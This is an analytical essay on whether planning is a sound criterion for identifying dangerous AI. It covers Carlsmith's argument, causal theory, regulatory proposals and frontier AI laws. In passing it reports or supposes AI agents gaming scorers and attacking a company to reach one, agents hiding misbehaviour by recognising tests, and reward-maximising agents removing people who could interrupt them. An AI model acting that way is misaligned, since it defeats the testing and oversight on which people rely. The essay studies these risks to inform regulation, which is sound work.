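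Critics who cite these cases against the planning criterion can be making either of two objections. One is that checking the AI alone misses dangerous tools, which is true, since protein models and Stuxnet would both pass such a check. The other is that the tools refute Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith has a good answer to this objection, because he says he is examining one specific worry among many, including others about existential catastrophe, and calls power-seeking the most salient route to catastrophe from *unintended* AI behaviour.

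His definitions keep to this restriction. He calls behaviour misaligned only if the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If an AI trying to make money on the stock market misjudges a share price, its failure is unintended but not misaligned. The Minab strike looks more like this, since the known errors were in the records. In another of his examples, Bob wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, an AI with the same goal. Fred is fully aligned with Bob, regardless of the effects on everyone else.

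The restriction fairly answers anyone who offers a bioweapon or the altered paperclip story as a refutation of Carlsmith. A developer can also reasonably ask separately whether it might lose control of a system and whether customers might misuse the system, because the two problems call for different work.

The answer misleads when people use the criterion to decide which AI systems are dangerous in general. It also leaves open whose intentions count. Carlsmith refers to the designers' intentions, so an AI sold to an army but secretly built to seize power for its designer would be aligned by his definition, though the army would be unlikely to agree. If designers recklessly deploy an AI that they think is likely to seek power in ways they don't want, Carlsmith counts the result as unintended, but he admits that this choice isn't particularly principled.

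The law has long dealt with cases between accident and intent. Suppose a bank gives a trading AI access to its customers' orders and tells it to make money, and the AI learns to trade ahead of the customers. Nobody told it to do this or checked whether it was doing so. A court could find the bank negligent without deciding whether the AI had planned anything.

A law that regulated only AI systems that plan would leave out many dangerous tools. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk more broadly, to include models that give expert-level help with biological weapons as well as models that evade their developers' control. But the act applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It doesn't cover Evo 2, which works only with genetic sequences and was trained with about 2 × 10^24 operations.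 President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't use planning as a criterion either, and its definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations. However, it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a European version of Maven, whether or not the system planned.

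## Necessary condition, sufficient condition or paradigm case

Whether the cases refute the planning criterion depends on how much it claims. It could mean any of six things:

- Planning is necessary for great harm.
- Planning is necessary for harm that resists correction.
- Planning is necessary for harm by power-seeking.
- Planning is sufficient, on its own, to make a system dangerous.
- Planning is sufficient together with other properties, such as a broad world model and advanced capability.
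- Strategically aware planners are the paradigm case of dangerous AI, and other things are dangerous to the degree that they resemble them.

One clear counterexample refutes a claim of necessity or sufficiency, but a claim about a paradigm is harder to refute.

| Case | Does it plan? | What does its model cover? | Does its harm resist correction? | Which claim does it count against? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
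| Chess engine | Yes | One board | It does none | Sufficient alone |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Roads and traffic | No | Sufficient alone |
| Most adults | Yes | Money, rank and power | Rarely | Sufficient with a broad model |
| Large company | Yes | Markets, law and politics | Sometimes | Sufficient with a broad model and advanced capability |
| Language-model agents of 2026 | Yes | Computers, companies and their own supervision | Partly | Sufficient with a broad model, since most runs do no harm |
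| 737 MAX control system | No | Nothing | Yes, in a narrow range | Necessary for great harm |
| Flash-crash selling program | No | Nothing | No | Necessary for great harm, but weakly |
| Slammer worm | No | Nothing | Yes | Necessary for power-seeking |
| Resistant bacteria | No | Nothing | Yes | Necessary for harm that resists correction |
| Market in banned alcohol | Only its members do | Nothing, as a whole | Yes | Necessary for harm that resists correction |
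| Retrained bank-run forecaster | No | Past results | Yes | Necessary for harm that resists correction |
| Protein-design model | Probably not | Sequences | Depends on the user | Necessary for great harm, if judged without its user |

### Which claims fail

The 737 MAX is enough to refute the claim that great harm requires planning. Bacteria are a counterexample to the narrower claim that harm that resists correction requires planning. For anyone who objects that bacteria aren't AI, the bank-run forecaster is another counterexample, because its forecast climbs back to 90% after a small correction.

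Whether power-seeking requires planning depends on what "seeking" means. If a system seeks power only when it acts in order to get it, power-seeking requires something close to planning by definition, but this doesn't help anyone predict which systems will end up with power. If gaining and keeping useful resources counts as seeking power, the Slammer worm is a counterexample.

Chess engines plan but aren't dangerous, so planning alone isn't sufficient to make a system dangerous. Carlsmith's estimates show that he also rejects the better claim that planning, strategic awareness and advanced capability are sufficient together. In 2021 he gave a probability of about 65% that people would be able to build systems with all three properties (APS systems) by 2070, and 5% for his whole argument. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a chance of catastrophe of about 8% if APS systems become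 feasible.

Some current models may already be APS systems. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Anthropic's Mythos model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Hacking is an advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, and agents built on such models have some strategic awareness, but most of their runs do no harm.

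Carlsmith deliberately set his capability condition low. It includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he says he is erring towards a necessary condition for risk rather than a sufficient one. He has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both, and he doubts that one exists. The table suggests that there isn't one for planning either.

He has another reason to keep the concept of planning in the argument. People could talk directly about AI systems that cause catastrophes, without mentioning agency or objectives, but they would still have to explain why anyone should expect such behaviour. Planning is part of his explanation, and it can help to explain one kind of disaster without being a good test for disasters in general.

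### One sufficient set among several

The philosopher J. L. Mackie described this kind of cause in 1965. Suppose a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned lamp could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. The short circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, but the other conditions would not have been sufficient without it. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is unnecessary but sufficient.

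Applied to the cases, the idea gives several separate routes to harm that resists correction:

- planning + a broad model + a faulty objective + access to the means + weak oversight
- copying + inherited variation + many hosts + incomplete treatment
- many competitors + the same incentive for each + a ready replacement for anyone who stops

Planning is an INUS condition only if the other conditions it combines with would not be sufficient without it. Planning meets this test fairly well in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had to work out what the scorer might be checking, find an unfamiliar company's weak points and change course when something failed, and it is hard to see how they could have done all that from fixed habit. Smaller cheats are less clear, since some may be habits learned in training.

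The INUS reading accommodates every row of the table. Chess engines are harmless because the other conditions needed for danger are missing, and bacteria are dangerous through a different set of conditions. But the INUS reading is a very weak claim. Oxygen is an INUS condition of house fires, and electricity is one of any AI catastrophe, yet nobody proposes using electricity to identify dangerous AI systems.

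Mackie answered the problem about oxygen by saying that people look for causes against a background they take for granted, which he called a causal field. Oxygen is part of the background for a house fire, but in a factory that keeps oxygen out of its machines, an oxygen leak could be the cause of a fire.

The same answer explains why planning has become less useful as a test. In 2021 few AI systems planned in the open world, so planning distinguished the worrying ones from the rest. Planning may have been just as necessary to the harm in the 2026 incidents, but nearly all the agents involved could plan, and the harmful runs differed from the others mainly in the agents' circumstances and training.

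### Resemblance to a paradigm

Carlsmith uses the word "paradigm" for planning itself, with a traveller as his example. How closely other behaviour resembles the traveller's depends on factors such as how flexible and sophisticated its models and plans are. His footnote about pathogens similarly ranks dangers by how closely they resemble power-seeking AI.

Resemblance to a planner is a poor general measure of danger. NASA's Remote Agent resembled a strategic planner far more than any bacterium does, yet controllers simply switched it off. A better ranking counts only features that affect how hard a thing is to correct, such as whether it copies itself, adapts to countermeasures, conceals its activity or gains resources. It places bacteria well above a self-driving car. But this ranking no longer measures resemblance to a planner. Planning is one way, perhaps eventually the most powerful,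 for a system to acquire those features.

The INUS reading therefore fits the cases best as an account of causes. The paradigm reading is vaguer, but researchers can use it to decide which systems to examine first. It also allows for differences of degree, which matter because most of the properties people have proposed adding to planning have no natural cut-off.

### Five qualifiers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no agreed definition of an agent. It describes AI systems as more agentic when they pursue more complex goals, work in more complex environments, plan and adapt independently, and act directly. In an online discussion of the Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues, one participant proposed a scale based on training. The participant argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards outcomes more, measures them over longer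 periods, gives the system faster feedback from the world, and makes the system's actions work through more of the world to produce results. The participant put a system trained for years on a company's share price, taking many actions a second, at the top of the scale.

Qualifiers like these can narrow the criterion, but each also excludes some dangerous planners that planning alone would have covered.

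| Qualifier | False positives it removes | False negatives it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Broad world model | Chess engines, route planners, power-plant schedulers | A worm that plans how to enter machines but has no model of its operators; an armed drone that plans only its path |
| Long horizon | Agents that fix one bug and stop | An attack that takes an afternoon; short-lived agents that pass their work on |
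| Wide range of actions | Game programs and most question-answering systems | A forecaster that plans to cause a bank run; a planner with one action, if that action is firing a missile |
| Autonomy | Assistants whose every step a person checks | Targeting software whose operators approve more than they can check; AI that plans a coup for its owner |
| Capability relative to opponents | Most people, and weak agents | Weak agents in large numbers, or facing defenders who aren't paying attention |

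Horizon can mean how long a system runs or how far into the future its goals extend. The AI researcher Michael Cohen has designed an agent that separates the two. It talks to a person in a sealed room and pursues only the reward it receives before the door opens. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode, so nothing the agent could do to the outside world would affect its reward. It might understand the whole world and still have no reason to influence anything outside the room. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen admitted that the arrangement would be inconvenient for a business that wanted its AI to deal with customers all day.

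Capability relative to opponents is the only one of the five that can change while the system stays the same. Cohen points out that people might build a world where escaping human control takes great intelligence, or drift into one where a system barely more intelligent than people could escape. Carlsmith similarly concedes that the tasks which bring power change as technology and society change. An inspector who measured only the system would therefore have to repeat the assessment whenever its surroundings changed.

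Requiring all five qualifiers can also miss many dangerous planners. Suppose an inspector checking for any one qualifier correctly recognises it in 90% of dangerous planners, and that the errors are independent. Only 59% of dangerous planners would then pass all five checks (0.9⁵). If three out of five were enough, the figure would be 99%, but there would be more false positives. If each check wrongly counts 30% of harmless planners, 0.2% of them would meet all five conditions, while 16% would meet at least three. Counting how many qualifiers a planner meets is one way to turn the paradigm reading into a rule.

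### Banning long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed the strictest rule based on planning. The rule would bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and tightly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main current example is a reinforcement learner trained on long tasks.

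The first step in the case for a ban is that a very advanced agent of this kind would be extremely good at maximising its reward, which means removing anything that might interrupt the reward, including people who might withhold it. The second is that testing wouldn't help, because an agent that could escape control might also recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Cohen expects that tricking agents with fake opportunities to escape would work for years, produce hundreds of papers, and then fail as soon as an agent saw through the trick.

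Cohen accepts that the rule would have false positives. He says that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody yet knows how to build them reliably or identify them. He wants governments to relax the rule as the science improves.

Cohen would exempt systems trained purely to imitate people, because he expects them to do only what people could do. That exemption would be hard to apply. In September 2024, he called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning and said most of their strength came from imitation, but developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning. Also, 10,000 copies of a system that imitates a skilled hacker well could do a great deal of damage, even if no single copy did anything superhuman.

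To assess capability, Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating how much computing power it would take to train an agent with them. Developers could build what they liked below that threshold. He was unsure where it should be, but thought it might be above 10^30 operations. So although the proposal defines its target by planning, the amount of computing power would decide many cases in practice.

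### Counting actions

Computing power used in training is a poor measure of an agent's ability when much of that ability comes from reasoning at length after training. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, considers also limiting the computing power used during reasoning, but finds several problems. One agent can store its results for another to use later, so it isn't clear where a piece of reasoning begins and ends. An agent can also work out a long solution once and then learn to repeat it in one step that takes little computing power.

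Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would instead set a limit for each type of agent on how many actions it may take before a person has to step in. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow T. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take in a row, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

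Unlike the planning criterion, the rule can be applied without looking inside the system. It could also cover systems that don't plan. Even a limit of 10,000 actions would have stopped Knight Capital's faulty program within seconds.

The proposal's weak point is the evidence it requires. To be 95% confident that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million per run, a regulator would need about 3 million runs without a catastrophe, and would need to repeat them for each new sequence length. Even those runs would provide little evidence about an agent that waited for a longer sequence before misbehaving. Osogami acknowledges that the proposal doesn't fully solve the problem, and intends it to slow the growth of autonomy.

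Groups of agents are another difficulty. Osogami suggests counting the actions of cooperating agents together, as one tree or graph, but has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI, where 1,200 agents exchanged messages. A limit of 100 actions per agent would have allowed them 120,000 actions in total.

The proposal also assumes that people can recognise and exclude any single action that is dangerous in itself. This is easy when the action is launching a missile, but a regulator might not recognise one genetic sequence or one published forecast as dangerous.

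### Measuring agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring agency directly and separately from intelligence. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking people), and goal persistence (how it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails).

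Their method would train simple classifiers to measure each property from a language model's internal activity. A controller would then shift that activity along the direction associated with the property until the measurement reached a chosen value between −1 and 1. They call these controls "agency sliders". Regulators could require tests at standard settings, set lower limits for sensitive industries and forbid anything above a ceiling. Insurers could charge more for higher settings.

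Reading a model's internal activity should make it harder for the model to pass a test by behaving well during it. But the method still needs testing across tasks and types of agent, as Boddy and Joseph acknowledge. An internal reading can also differ from what a system does. Leela's chess network sometimes found the right move internally and then played another.

It is also unclear whether less agency always means less danger. An AI that helped its owner carry out a coup might have very flexible preferences, since it would want whatever the owner wanted. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure could combine low rigidity and independence with high persistence, for reliability. Persistence is useful when a pump fails, but it also kept the OpenAI agents looking for new ways to reach the scorer.

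### What the laws use

No law appears to have adopted any of these three criteria by late 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the frontier AI laws and bills that CSIS compared, whether a model is covered depends mainly on training computation, cost or the developer's revenue.

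California's act counts the computation used for original training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. It doesn't count the computation a model uses when it answers, so Osogami's objection applies to the act. Loss of control appears in the act only among the harms that developers must assess, so the law defines the systems it covers separately from the outcomes it is meant to prevent.

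The European Union sets its threshold for the strictest duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds. The EU's AI Office can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, so it can correct false negatives. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he warned that small specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered.

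The EU's AI Act also has no legal definition of an AI agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that legislators chose a technology-neutral definition of AI so that they wouldn't have to keep updating it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of official definitions, likewise finds that public bodies rely on existing concepts such as automated systems instead of defining "agentic" as a legal term.

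Some proposed laws come closer to a planning criterion:

- Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", as well as AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks.
- A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a programme to assess systems that can operate autonomously for long periods, among other things, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. But Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a computing threshold decides which developers have to take part.
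- A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) names planning as one of several human abilities and requires a covered model to have at least two. A model that could handle language and analysis would meet that condition without planning.

Guidance has moved faster than legislation. Larry Catá Backer, a law professor, compares 13 official and voluntary documents on agentic AI, including China's 2026 opinions on intelligent agents and Singapore's voluntary framework. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), the documents cover systems capable of sustained, multi-step autonomous action with tools, which is close to Osogami's concern. Backer finds that words such as "autonomy" and "oversight" recur across the documents but serve very different purposes, from protecting rights in Europe to socialist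 modernisation in China.

### Screening 1,000 systems

Legislators may have good reasons to avoid a criterion that a philosopher would accept. Carlsmith doesn't require that it be easy to tell whether a system plans, which is reasonable in a theory but awkward for an inspector. And while a theory should explain the cases correctly, a legal rule should limit the total harm from its errors, some of which are far more harmful than others.

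Suppose a regulator has to screen 1,000 AI systems, ten of which could do serious harm that is hard to correct. Six of the ten are strategically aware planners. The other four don't plan: a program that copies itself, a protein-design model, a forecaster that can set off bank runs, and a fixed controller for lethal equipment. Reviewing a system costs $50,000 and prevents any harm it would do. Each dangerous system that isn't reviewed has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $10 million.

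The regulator considers four rules. The longest covers capable, strategically aware planners, as well as anything that copies itself, designs biological sequences or controls lethal equipment.

| Which systems to review | Number reviewed | Dangerous systems missed | Systems classified correctly | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 99.0% | $100 million |
| All planners | 500 | 4 | 50.2% | $65 million |
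| Capable, strategically aware planners | 40 | 4 | 96.2% | $42 million |
| Those planners plus the added categories | 150 | 1 | 85.8% | $17.5 million |

Reviewing nothing classifies the most systems correctly, because dangerous systems are so rare, but it is also the most expensive choice. The longest list costs the least, even though it flags 141 harmless systems. It is too untidy for anyone to propose as a theory of what makes AI dangerous. Reviewing all planners is worse than reviewing only the capable, strategically aware ones, because it adds 460 harmless systems and catches no additional dangerous ones.

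The best rule also depends on what happens to flagged systems. If the regulator banned them instead of reviewing them, and each harmless one was worth $20 million to its users, using the longest list would destroy $2.8 billion of value to prevent an expected $90 million of damage. Even banning the 40 capable planners would cost $680 million, which would be worthwhile only if each of the six dangerous ones carried an expected loss of more than about $113 million. Cohen and colleagues are worried about extinction, and a 1% chance of that would easily justify the cost. Someone who expects only billion-dollar accidents should prefer reviews.

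The figures assume that a review always works, an assumption Cohen rejects for advanced planners. If all six planners recognised the review as a test and behaved well, a regulator using the longest list would stop three dangerous systems instead of nine. A fixed controller can cheat a test only if somebody has built the cheat in, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the system could have planned to pass, so a regulator has reason to find out whether a system plans even if the law doesn't use planning to decide which systems to review.
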